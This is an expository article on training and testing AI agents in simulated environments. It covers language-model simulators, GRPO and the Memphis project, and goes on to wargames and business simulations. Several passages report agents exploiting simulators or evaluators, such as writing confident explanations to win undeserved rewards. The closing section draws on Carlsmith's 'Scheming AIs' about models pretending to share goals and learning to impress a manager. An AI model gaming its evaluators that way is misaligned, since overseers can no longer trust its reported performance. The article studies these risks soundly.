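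This saves a great deal of programming, but the language model has to make up whatever the developer didn't supply. In an example from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), an agent looks up a customer record that the simulator was never given, and the simulator generates a plausible one with a date of birth, a home address and a credit card. A made-up birthday does no harm if the agent only has to learn to look customers up, but if the simulator makes up how customers react to a price rise, the agent's whole strategy may be based on false reactions.

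### Several attempts from the same start

Language-model simulators suit a training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method scores each attempt against the others. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Mind*, give the formula:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

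Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The group average serves the same purpose as the baseline in REINFORCE, so the agent doesn't need a separate network to estimate values.

Suppose an agent tries four times to renegotiate a shop's lease and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

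The rewards can also favour finishing in fewer steps. Yu and colleagues give a reward of 10 for a success and subtract 0.1 for every step before the last, so a success after 11 steps scores 9 and one after 31 steps scores 7. In a group where every attempt succeeds, the agent still learns to prefer the shorter ones.

The attempts need to start from the same situation, because otherwise an easy start would look like skill. Yu and colleagues can ensure this because their agent acts in text games and on Android devices. A developer can also delete a simulated landlord's conversation and start again, whereas a real landlord would remember the earlier offers.

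A language model's prediction can even replace the real outcome. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), the agent writes a solution to a research task, and a language model predicts the score the solution would get if run. The agent's advantage is the predicted score minus the group's average predicted score. This avoids running every solution, though the paper cautions that a prediction can differ from the real outcome.

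Group comparison cancels the errors that affect every solution equally. If the language model overrates every solution by 10 points, the group average also rises by 10 and the advantages stay the same. Uneven errors remain, and they make simulator exploitation possible. If the model overrates only the solutions that come with a confident explanation, those get an undeserved advantage every time, and the agent learns to write confident explanations.

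### What agents have learned from simulated replies

Li and colleagues tested whether training on simulated replies can replace training on real software. They used OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve programs such as a calendar, email and a spreadsheet. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate 30,000 invented examples, which a larger model had produced from 76 recorded ones. It then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that need one program. In one version, the benchmark's own software replied to the agent. In the other, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the replies and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The test tasks needed two or three programs:

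| Training | Success with two programs | Success with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then the benchmark's software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then simulated replies | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulated replies seem to have helped because they were more informative than the real ones. When the agent made a mistake, the benchmark's software returned a short, fixed error message. In the example Li and colleagues show, o4-mini generated a reply with the reason, which was that an appointment overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the mistake. A less realistic simulator can train an agent better, at least when the agent needs to learn a skill and is then tested in the actual software.

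Li and colleagues also used τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and a retailer. Reinforcement learning on simulated replies added less there, raising the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 51.0. They did not compare simulated with real training on this benchmark because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulates its customers. A high score therefore shows that an agent can satisfy GPT-4.1.

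Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, argue more generally that an agent can learn from an unrealistic simulator if the experience is varied and informative and actions have sensible consequences. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on recorded interactions that each include a written explanation of why the action led to its result. DreamGym looks up similar past interactions before it predicts a reply. It describes a web page as a plain list of its buttons and products instead of reproducing the page's code.

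DreamGym also creates new tasks by modifying those on which the agent's results vary most. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance is p × (1 − p). This is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, when the agent can learn nothing from group comparison. Without the new tasks, the success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

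Chen and colleagues compared three ways to train the same agents. The table shows the success rates of one of their three models, trained with GRPO. ALFWorld is a household described in text, and WebArena consists of working websites.

| Test | 80,000 steps in the benchmark | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
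| ALFWorld | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

They repeated this with three models and two learning algorithms on both WebShop and ALFWorld, which gives 12 comparisons. Agents that trained only on simulated steps did worse than those that trained in the benchmark in 10 of the 12, by an average of 3.7 percentage points over all 12. Agents that trained on simulated steps and then on 5,000 steps in the benchmark did better in 9 of the 12, also by an average of 3.7 points. Simulated practice therefore worked best when followed by a much smaller amount of practice in the benchmark.

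In WebArena, simulated training beat training in the benchmark every time, but success rates remained low. Chen and colleagues write that these rates exceed 30%, but their table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. The phrase "simulated steps only" also does not count the recorded interactions that DreamGym learned from. All three benchmarks are computer programs, so these experiments test transfer from one simulation to another.

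### Training for real software

For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained language models specifically to simulate software, using more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, websites, search engines and other tools. The team then tested some of the resulting agents on working software and the live web.

The simulator was far from exact. A separate language model scored its replies by comparing them with recorded real ones. The simulator's largest version averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. The score for simulated search engines was only 37.8, probably because a simulator has no access to the web's current contents.

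The team therefore built 1,000 fictional worlds rather than imitate the web. Each world had its own database of invented facts, which the simulator used to return search results. The agent couldn't answer from memory, because the facts existed nowhere else, and it wouldn't later mistake an invented fact for a real one. Training in the simulator raised the agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 on a test of collecting information from the actual web. When trained with a live search engine instead, the same agent reached 45.6 over the first 60 rounds of training.

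The two agents also learned different reading habits. Before training, the agent opened about 2.5 pages per task to read in full. Training in the fictional worlds raised this to about 4, while training with the live search engine reduced it to about 1.5. The team had instructed the simulator to keep complete answers out of its search summaries, so the agent trained there learned to open more pages. Real summaries often contain the answer, so the other agent learned to open fewer.

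In this case, the simulator's unrealistic behavior made the agent more thorough, which helped it on the real web. Unrealistic behavior could also easily teach an agent something harmful. If a simulated supplier always gives in after the third request, the agent will learn to ask three times, and a real supplier may stop answering.

Simulated training without such designed obstacles helped much less. On Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 software applications, the agent's success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after this training. It rose instead to 36.1% when the team gave the simulator a summary of each environment's hidden state, such as the contents of its databases, and specified which errors and incomplete results it should produce. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, the rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without this guidance and to 33.8% with it.

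The quality of the simulator also affected the scores. The team trained agents in 4,000 simulated office-style environments and tested them on two benchmarks. With a general-purpose language model as the simulator, scores changed from 65.4 to 66.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 47.8 on the other. With the specially trained simulator, they rose to 69.7 and 55.0.

These results are good evidence that an agent can learn to use real software from simulated replies. Software is easier to simulate than people because it follows fixed rules that recur in the recordings, while people may take offence or hold out for a better offer.

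### Successes that did not survive a replay

Even with fixed rules, a language model can simulate a consistent world that doesn't exist. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, found a simple way to detect this. They let an agent solve tasks inside a language-model simulator, recorded its actions, and then repeated exactly the same actions in the original environment. Here are the results for ALFWorld, where the agent solved 93% of tasks when it worked in the original from the start:

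| Simulator | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written instructions only | 97% | 3% |
| Language model with a record of rules and state | 88% | 85% |

In one task, the agent used the command "put" to place a tissue box. ALFWorld doesn't support that command, so nothing should have happened. But the simpler simulator output that the agent had placed the box, and its later responses were consistent with that. The agent therefore completed the task in the simulator, from a state that the actual game never reached.

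The better simulator, Trace2Env, works from recordings of past interactions. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts the available commands, typical replies and recurring rules from them. During the task, the simulator uses this information and separately tracks the current state, such as which objects the agent is carrying. A checking program can reject a proposed change before it takes effect. In the tissue-box task, the simulator correctly replied that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the right command.

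The agent scored lower in the more faithful simulator because that simulator blocked actions that wouldn't have worked in reality. A company that chose the simulator with the higher score would have ended up with the less faithful one, where the agent's successes almost never carried over to the real setting.

The replay is a harsh test, since an agent in the original game would see that "put" had failed and could try something else. The agents also didn't learn from the simulators, but an agent that trained in the simpler one would earn rewards for using "put" and would presumably use it more. The gap was smaller in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where successful replays rose from 45% with the simpler simulator to 60% with Trace2Env, compared with 85% for an agent that worked in the laboratory directly.

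### Two workers in Cairo

Ahmed and Khalil compared a language model's simulation with a real project involving people. In October 2026, they had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat. It had five afternoon shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible. The workers could buy parts and assemble them, but only a technician could do the wiring. GPT-6.1 Sol could also send emails, search the web and have an AI voice agent phone shops.

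The model built two lamps. Its design was sound, with a small light that a technician wired for 50 pounds and a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. But when a worker found a shop with five of these stands, the model bought only one. It later sent parts for six more lights to a technician 75 minutes away and paid 600 pounds for the work and 865 pounds for the rides. It still had no stands for those lights, and the second lamp used a stand made of card.

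Shops in the city couldn't supply an item at the first request in 12 of 19 cases, and about 60 calls and emails produced no usable quotes. But Ahmed and Khalil conclude that the model's own decisions held it back more than the shops or the workers did.

They then built Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts, so that other agents could attempt the same project. Their first versions were ordinary programs with rules for what workers could do. Every round of checks found a new case the rules didn't cover, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop, and each repair risked breaking something else. They replaced most of the rules with one language model, another copy of GPT-6.1 Sol, that plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

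The language model filled gaps differently each time. In one trial, the simulated workers couldn't find the delivery address without the internet, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, they found it easily. Ahmed and Khalil therefore wrote a facts file, which fixes such details before a trial starts. It lists the stock, prices and referrals that the real workers found at 23 businesses. For details that an agent might ask about but the real workers hadn't observed, such as another shop's stock, the file contains values drawn at random from a plausible range. These values are redrawn for each version of the city, which is a form of domain randomisation.

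The simulated city was also too easy. In an early version, an agent made lamps by taping light strips inside card tubes without ever testing the design, and every lamp worked. When the language model chose the workers' mistakes itself, all nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes. The real workers had misread instructions, taken wrong turns and changed their route without saying so, with each worker making a mistake about once every one to two hours.

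Ahmed and Khalil corrected this with measured rates. They went through the real chats, counted how often each kind of setback occurred, and told the language model to reproduce those rates. A separate program now draws the workers' mistakes at random and tells the language model to act them out. This is how some of the simulated rates compared with the real ones:

| Event | Real project | Ten simulated trials |
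|---|---|---|
| A shop can't supply an item at the first request | 12 of 19 (63%) | 289 of 348 (83%) |
| A long car ride takes longer than the app estimated | 4 of 6 (67%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| A technician or shop misses a promised wiring time | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| A phone call or email brings a usable quote | 0 of 63 (0%) | 14 of 251 (6%) |
| A worker's photo needs a second attempt or a question | 9 of 53 (17%) | 47 of 330 (14%) |

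The 90% intervals of the real and simulated rates overlap for six of the eight setbacks compared. This is a weak test because the real project had so few cases. Three of its five promises were missed, for example, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 85%. Estimating that rate to within about 10 points either way would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like this one.

The missed wiring times also show how an overlap can hide a serious mistake. All six misses in the simulation came from one shop that withdrew its offer. The simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, because the facts file described only one technician as ever being late. Adding delays like those in the chats would mean an estimated 0.04 fewer lamps per trial in the trials with a hint, but 1.2 to 2.3 fewer if delays on the day of collection lasted two hours.

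### What the scores from Memphis mean

GPT-6.1 Sol managed the simulated project in five versions of the city, once with a page of advice from a "previous project manager" and once without. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, did the same three times in each. The average numbers of finished lamps were:

| Manager | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

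The hint covers where to buy parts, who can wire them and the scarcity of stands. It also includes a warning against comparing a stand's price with the price of a small electrical part instead of with the whole budget. GPT-6.1 Sol made that mistake in the simulation much as it had in Cairo. In one trial it turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms in the first fifteen minutes, and later had the workers strap lights to water bottles. The large gain suggests that the model could carry out a good plan but rarely found one.

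The result without the hint roughly matches the real project, in which the model had a design but no finished lamp after its first two shifts. But one real attempt is very little to compare with, and Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that their method produces some of the resemblance. They copied the shortage of stands from the real project and developed the simulation already knowing how the model had failed. They also based the hint on GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, which may explain why it helped Claude Opus 5.5 less.

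The paper traces errors in the simulation to three sources. One is that the language model may depart from the facts file, as when a simulated technician refused work that the file allowed. Other copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read the full records of every trial to find such departures. They judged that one departure in GPT-6.1 Sol's ten final trials had plausibly changed the number of lamps.

The facts and rates can also be inaccurate because they come from few observations. Data from more projects would reduce this error, and comparing simulated setbacks with real ones gives a rough check on it.

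The remaining source of error is what the workers never observed, such as the stock of a shop they didn't visit. None of the checks can measure this error, because there is nothing to compare the simulation with. An audit will confirm that a simulated shop had the four stands listed in its file, even if the real shop closed last year.

Ahmed and Khalil estimated how much of each trial involved the 23 businesses that the real workers or their manager had dealt with. Of the entries in the simulator's log that name a business, 67% without the hint and 75% with it mention only those 23. Both figures overstate how much of a trial rests on real experience, because some details of even those businesses are drawn from a range. Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with other businesses more often, so its score depends more on guesses.

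The simulated city also contains only what the facts file lists, so a worker can't find an unlisted shop however long they search. An agent that trained in Memphis might therefore learn that persistent searching is pointless, even though giving up the search was one of the real manager's main failings.

Memphis is an evaluation, and no agent has trained in it so far. Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that its scores predict success with real workers. They point out that training would move an agent towards situations that the original project never reached, so the simulator would need new real projects as the policy changed. Each update to the simulator could take another week of people's work, whereas improving a policy in a game needs only more computing.

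### A simulated vending machine and real shops

Ahmed and Khalil began by observing that models which do well on simulated business tasks still make basic mistakes in real work. Vending-Bench and Anthropic's shop experiments illustrate this. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench in February 2025. An agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets the prices of a simulated vending machine and pays a small daily fee. A formula calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it was unreliable, and its worst run lost money.

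Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7, a later model, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving them discount codes and free products, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

The customers in Vending-Bench could only buy or not buy. They could not plead for a discount, invent a reason why they deserved one or tell their colleagues that it had worked. The benchmark therefore omitted the part of shopkeeping that the model in the real trial handled worst. The comparison isn't exact, because the two trials used different models and tools.

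Anthropic described a second phase of the experiment in December 2025. With newer models, better record-keeping and stricter procedures for quoting prices, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk it into bad deals. By then Andon Labs had released a harder version of Vending-Bench, with late deliveries, suppliers who try to overcharge and customers who demand refunds. These simulated suppliers and customers still do only what the designers thought to include.

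### Simulated answers and real ones

Researchers have checked simulated people most thoroughly in surveys and psychology experiments, where a language model can answer the same questions as real participants. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each in 2024 and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The simulated answers matched their first answers 85% as well as their own second answers did. The match was weaker in economic games, which are closer to strategy because players have to decide how to treat someone else.

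Language models can also predict how groups of people react. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues described 70 American survey experiments to GPT-4 and asked how people would respond to each version of the material. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 did at least as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended. This suggests a language model could help a company discard weak advertising messages before testing the rest on customers.

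Both findings concern single answers to fixed questions. A planning agent has longer conversations, chooses its own questions, and learns to favour whatever the simulated person responds to best. Average accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual ones such an agent will end up asking.

James Bisbee and colleagues were more critical in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, also from 2024. They asked ChatGPT to play Americans of particular ages, incomes and political views and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The average ratings were close to those in a national survey. But the simulated people's answers varied too little, the links between their backgrounds and their opinions were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

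Simulated customers who vary too little can mislead a planner even when their average is right. Suppose the most that each of a shop's real customers would pay for a product ranges evenly from 6 to 14 pounds, with an average of 10. The simulated customers' maximum prices have the same average but range only from 9 to 11. An agent trained on them will charge 9 pounds, since every simulated customer buys at that price, and will predict revenue of 9 pounds per customer.

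Only 62.5% of the real customers would pay 9 pounds, so the shop would earn about 5.63 pounds per customer. At 7 pounds, 87.5% would buy and it would earn about 6.13 pounds per customer. Trying two or three prices in a real shop would reveal the problem, but comparing the average that real and simulated customers would pay would not.

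## Military and business strategy, where real outcomes are rare

A government can't try out an invasion the way a retailer can try a new price for a week, and a company that builds a factory for a new kind of battery may wait ten years to learn whether it chose well. Researchers who study such decisions therefore use simulated outcomes both to train a policy and to judge it, and they have few or no real outcomes to compare with the results.

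### An air campaign against a simulated enemy

Military planners call their own side Blue and the enemy Red. The NATO conference paper *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, presents a planning aid called Red Force Response. The consultancy Frazer-Nash developed it for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. It trains an agent to command Red, so that Blue's planners can see how an enemy might defeat their plan.

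In the air scenario, Blue armour advances on two bridges under cover of surface-to-air missiles. Red must destroy the armour before it takes the bridges. Red's forces include fighters, strike aircraft, aircraft that attack air defences, and a satellite that reports to a ground station. A battle lasts up to an hour, in steps of ten seconds, and at each step a Red unit can move to a neighbouring cell or use its weapon. The agent earns a point for each Blue unit it destroys and another for destroying all the armour, and receives a small penalty for every step.

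Training for 17,587 episodes and testing the result took about 16 hours on one rented computer. The trained agent won 91% of 200 test battles, while a human user's plan won 27%. Chance could move the 91% by about four points either way, much less than the gap between the two, so the agent clearly found a better plan for this battle in this simulator. However, the human planner presumably didn't get thousands of attempts, as the agent did.

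The 91% is Red's win rate in the simulator, not a real Red force's chance of winning. The simulator, an open-source program called RET, uses generic aircraft and weapons and leaves out fuel, fatigue, morale and maintenance. One of the agent's tactics was to wait at the edge of the air defences' range until all the aircraft that attack such defences could strike at once. Real aircraft burn fuel while they wait, so this tactic may work only because the simulator ignores fuel. Chance and colleagues add that a real commander might not accept the risks the agent took.

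The result also depends on how Blue behaves. The agent learned to concentrate its fighters in the south-west of the map, where they destroyed the Blue aircraft sent to attack Red's ground station. The same deployment could fail against a commander who attacked from another direction. This Blue force did not learn from its defeats, and Chance and colleagues suggest training a Blue agent in future work.

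Only real campaigns could show whether 91% is about right, and no army will repeat the same campaign enough times to find out. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a plan that wins 91% of the time from one that wins half the time. If the tester ran ten campaigns and accepted the higher figure after at least eight wins, the chance of error would be about 5% for either plan.

These gaps matter less for the tool's intended purpose than they would for an agent commanding real forces. A Blue planner who wants a list of possible threats loses only some time if one of them turns out to be impossible. But the tool can't find an attack that the simulator can't represent. Chance and colleagues would use RET alongside a more detailed simulator.

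### Curiosity as a reward

The published rewards for the air scenario don't include curiosity, so the 91% isn't evidence for or against it. Chance and colleagues compared curiosity rewards in a second scenario, in which Red defends a stretch of coast against two groups of tanks and a frigate that follow a fixed plan. This scenario runs in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator that several armed forces use.

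Like the reward Dann and colleagues used to find simulator errors, the curiosity reward is larger when a neural network predicts the next situation badly. As the network learns, familiar situations stop producing this reward, so the agent has to look for new ones. Here the network learns to predict only the simulator, so curiosity can lead the agent to situations it hasn't visited, but never to something the simulator omits.

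Chance and colleagues trained three agents: one with ordinary rewards for moving, attacking and winning, one with curiosity alone, and one with both. The agent with both won 85% of 500 test battles, outperforming the agent with ordinary rewards by 18% and the curious one by 14%. The curious agent therefore did better than the agent with ordinary rewards, even though it received no reward for winning.

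A flaw in the ordinary rewards may help explain this. An attack earned 5 points, while each extra step before a victory reduced the speed bonus by only 1 point, so an agent that was already winning could apparently gain by prolonging the battle. Because combat in this simulator is partly random, curiosity can also reward fights that teach the agent nothing, just as it can reward watching television static. The comparison used only one agent for each type of reward, so it can't show how much of the difference came from luck in training.

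### What separates a wargame from Go and StarCraft

Dstl had earlier commissioned *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study of whether methods that succeeded in games would work for wargames. The study compares several games feature by feature. The wargame in the table is an earlier version of the simulator in the coastal scenario.

| Feature | Go | StarCraft II | Command wargame |
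|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions at one decision | Up to 361 | 100 million or more | More than 10 billion |
| What a player can see | Everything | Areas near the player's units | Areas near the player's units |
| Result of an action | Certain | Partly random | Partly random |
| Final result | Win or loss | Win or loss | Points on a scale |
| Starting situation | Always the same | Varies | Varies |

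StarCraft is much closer to a wargame than Go is, but a StarCraft player sees whatever any of their units can see. A real commander relies on reports, and a unit under fire may send only a rough estimate of the enemy's strength. Goodman and colleagues found that computer wargames rarely modelled this either. An agent trained only with perfect reports gets no practice at handling unreliable ones.

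Someone also has to decide how many points a lost tank is worth compared with a captured town. Goodman and colleagues warn that poorly chosen weights can produce implausible play, and that weights can make an agent less likely to explore strategies its designers didn't favour. They suggest looking for several policies instead, such as one that minimises casualties and another that destroys as many enemy units as possible. A commander can then see the trade-off before choosing.

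Computers have an advantage with rare events. In one of the paper's examples, a player spots a camouflaged tank column early in perhaps 5% of games, which changes the whole battle. People can usually play a large wargame only a few times, and in five games they would have a 23% chance of seeing this even once. A computer can play thousands of games and include the event at the right frequency, if the simulator's 5% is correct.

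Speed is a more practical obstacle. The air scenario trained at about 735 steps per second and the coastal one at about 85. At the air scenario's speed, the 260 billion steps used to train the Generals.io agent would take about 11 years.

### Dividing a large battle into smaller decisions

A battle with hundreds of units is hard to learn even in a fast simulator. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes a hierarchy like an army's. A commander sets broad goals, managers turn them into tasks for groups of units, and operators move single units. Each level trains while the others stay fixed, so that it doesn't have to adapt to changes in them.

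Each level also gets a different view of the map. In Atlatl, the school's deliberately simple combat simulator, a 20-by-20 map with 17 facts about each cell gives a network 6,800 numbers. The commander gets a coarse 5-by-5 summary of 425 numbers. An operator gets a 7-by-7 grid of 833 numbers, centred on its own unit, with distant units summarised at the edge. This grid stays the same size on a larger map, so a policy trained on a small map can also run on a large one.

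A coarse summary loses detail. Goodman and colleagues point out that moving an infantry company a few metres usually changes little, unless the company leaves a wood and enters open ground in sight of the enemy. The summary may treat both positions as the same.

In an early test on a 10-by-10 map, with two to four units a side, agents trained with the full view averaged 1,096 points, those trained with the local view averaged 1,071, and a hand-written program averaged 814. These games all began from the same position. With random starting positions, the local agents learned much faster than the agent with the full view, but Black and Darken had not yet compared them with the hand-written program.

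The design also keeps a collection of policies. Before each action, separate networks predict the final score each policy would achieve, and the unit follows the policy with the highest prediction. This improved performance by 62.6% over the best single policy, and adding policies helped even when the new ones were worse overall. However, the predictions are based on a particular opponent, so the unit could choose badly against a different one.

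Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that no AI agent had yet generally outperformed humans at wargaming. *From Rules to Reasoning* (Straford, Reliford and Milligan, 2026) reports better coordination and tactics among drones in a simulated game of capture the flag, though with only three drones on each side.

### A business simulation with eight rounds

Business schools use simulators too, mainly to teach. In Back Bay Battery, a player runs a battery company for eight rounds and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and an emerging one. Spending on the emerging technology lowers profit now and may raise revenue later.

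In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models play a business simulation and compared their results with those of 249 MBA students who had played it earlier. The models were not trained on the simulation, and Allen and McDonald disguised its identifying details in case the models had read about it. The score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the simulation's emerging technology.

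Scores rose from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025, and the best of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average. The later GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below both the students and several earlier models, partly because they concentrated on the established business. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the test doesn't show how their successors would do.

A different scoring rule might have changed the ranking. The later models made high total profits, which many shareholders would welcome, but they lost points for weak growth in the emerging technology. The simulator also fixes in advance how well that technology will do. Many promising technologies fail in reality, and a company that backs one can lose more than one that stays with its old product. The test is therefore better evidence of how well a model manages this company's dilemma than of how well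 it would recognise a real opportunity.

Language models can also play the opponents. In Mazarr's *AI as Strategist* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves in scenarios of national strategy. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could get caught in a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, and no one knows how real governments would have reacted.

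### Whether a simulator can replace real data

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that self-play in a simulator can produce superhuman strategists for the real world. His Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, responds to a comment by a reader, Isaac King, who argued that the world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. King concluded that a computer could simulate the world and train a neural network on the results, even if the world allows many more possible moves than chess.

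Lee accepts this for simple physical tasks, such as a robot hand turning a Rubik's Cube. His main objection is that an accurate simulator needs the data it is supposed to replace. Waymo could check its simulator against tens of millions of miles of real driving. If China were planning to invade Taiwan, it could not carry out practice invasions to collect similar data.

King's argument also leaves out the starting conditions. Chess always begins from the same position, but an invasion planner would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons it has kept secret, how strong morale is, and whether Americans would support intervention, and the laws of physics don't supply these facts. Suppose a simulator correctly gives a plan a 90% chance of success if the defenders' morale collapses and a 20% chance if it holds. The plan's overall chance of success is 55% if the probability of a collapse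 is 50%, but 27% if that probability is 10%. Simulating more battles can make the 90% and 20% estimates more precise, but it can't show how likely a collapse is.

A planner who doesn't know whether morale will hold can use domain randomisation to look for a strategy that works either way. King's approach can help if such a strategy exists. Otherwise, the choice depends on information from outside the simulator.

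Lee's second example is a rocket. Engineers may order a part that can't withstand the heat, forget a step before launch, or overlook how fuel sloshes in a tank. He argues that if they understood such a failure well enough to build a simulator that predicts it, they could avoid it in the rocket itself.

Lee's argument seems too strong. Engineers can know the equations for how fuel moves without knowing that a particular tank and steering system will together make a rocket unstable. The hide-and-seek agents rode boxes because of rules that the simulator's developers had written. Simulation can reveal unexpected combinations of known causes, and Lee's argument applies much better to causes that nobody included in the simulator.

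The essay appears to date from the winter of 2023–24, and some of its facts are out of date. Lee wrote that Waymo's driverless service did not use freeways, but Waymo later extended the service to freeways, where it had serious problems at closed lanes. Language models can also predict some human answers far better than Lee expected of computers, though that does not make them reliable models of an opposing general. His point about police officers directing traffic has held up better, since Waymo issued a recall over that problem in 2026.

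Waymo reported in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on roads and 20 billion in simulation, or a thousand simulated miles for each real one. Simulation can greatly multiply the practice that real data make possible, but an invasion planner has very little relevant data to start with.

### Learning from real consequences

David Silver, who led work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, share some of Lee's doubts but draw a more optimistic conclusion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that agents trained in simulators mastered closed problems with precise rewards but did not extend that success to open-ended problems in the real world. They want future agents to learn from long streams of real experience.

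Such an agent would carry what it learned from one month to the next and take its rewards from measured consequences, such as profit, exam results or a user's resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton contrast this with rewards from experts who judge an action before anyone has seen its results, since an agent trained on those judgments can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. The agent would still plan with a learned simulator, but would keep correcting it as new outcomes arrived. To keep the rewards in line with what people want, a second network could choose and combine the measurements, and users' feedback would adjust that network.

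"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as one of its main examples. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs in mathematics and generated 100 million more. This is impressive evidence for learning by trial and error, but a program checks every proof by exact rules, so in this respect mathematics is closer to Go than to business.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep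 updating its approximations, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Continual learning works best when outcomes come often. A retailer that reviews 500 prices every week gets 26,000 results a year. If it opens two shops a year, it gets 20 results in a decade, and by then its customers, rivals and managers may all have changed. Even the simple choice between plans A and B in the earlier example needed a few dozen episodes. Silver and Sutton's approach could therefore improve a retailer's pricing long before it improved its expansion strategy, and a country that fights one war in a generation would learn even more slowly.

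### From short tasks to long plans

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' goals, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers training a model to maximise a company's profit over a year. He writes that developers can't run many year-long episodes because "there isn't enough time". Running 17,587 of them, as many as in the air scenario, would take 17,587 years one at a time, or more than 17 years with a thousand companies at once. An agent might avoid this wait by learning on short tasks and applying the same skills to long ones, which Carlsmith also discusses.

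It is reasonable to expect some transfer from shorter tasks to longer ones. A planner that has learned to combine hours into days and days into weeks may be able to combine months into years in the same way. It could also apply a short-term prediction repeatedly, or reason from general facts about how companies work. Developers could lengthen the tasks gradually, so that training selects against ways of planning that fail over longer periods.

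The untested part of the range would still be large. Going from one day to 10,000 days, or about 27 years, takes a little over 13 doublings, and training on tasks of up to 100 days covers only the first half of them. New causes also appear over longer periods, such as a rival's new factory or a damaged reputation, and an agent that never met them in training may not allow for them. The problem of growing errors also returns, because a ten-year forecast in monthly steps takes 120 predictions, each based on the one before.

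Carlsmith describes another method, which rewards short-term behaviour according to how well people think it serves the long-term goal. For example, a manager could review an agent's work every week and reward whatever seems likely to raise profit next year. Chess programs similarly judge a move before the game ends by estimating the value of the resulting position. But the results of millions of finished games correct those estimates, while the manager's judgement may go uncorrected for years.

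The agent may therefore learn to impress the manager. Even an honest review can miss something important. Carlsmith gives the example of a plan that looks good for the company but may harm outsiders. An agent may also carry its skills over to a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there, as in CoinRun.

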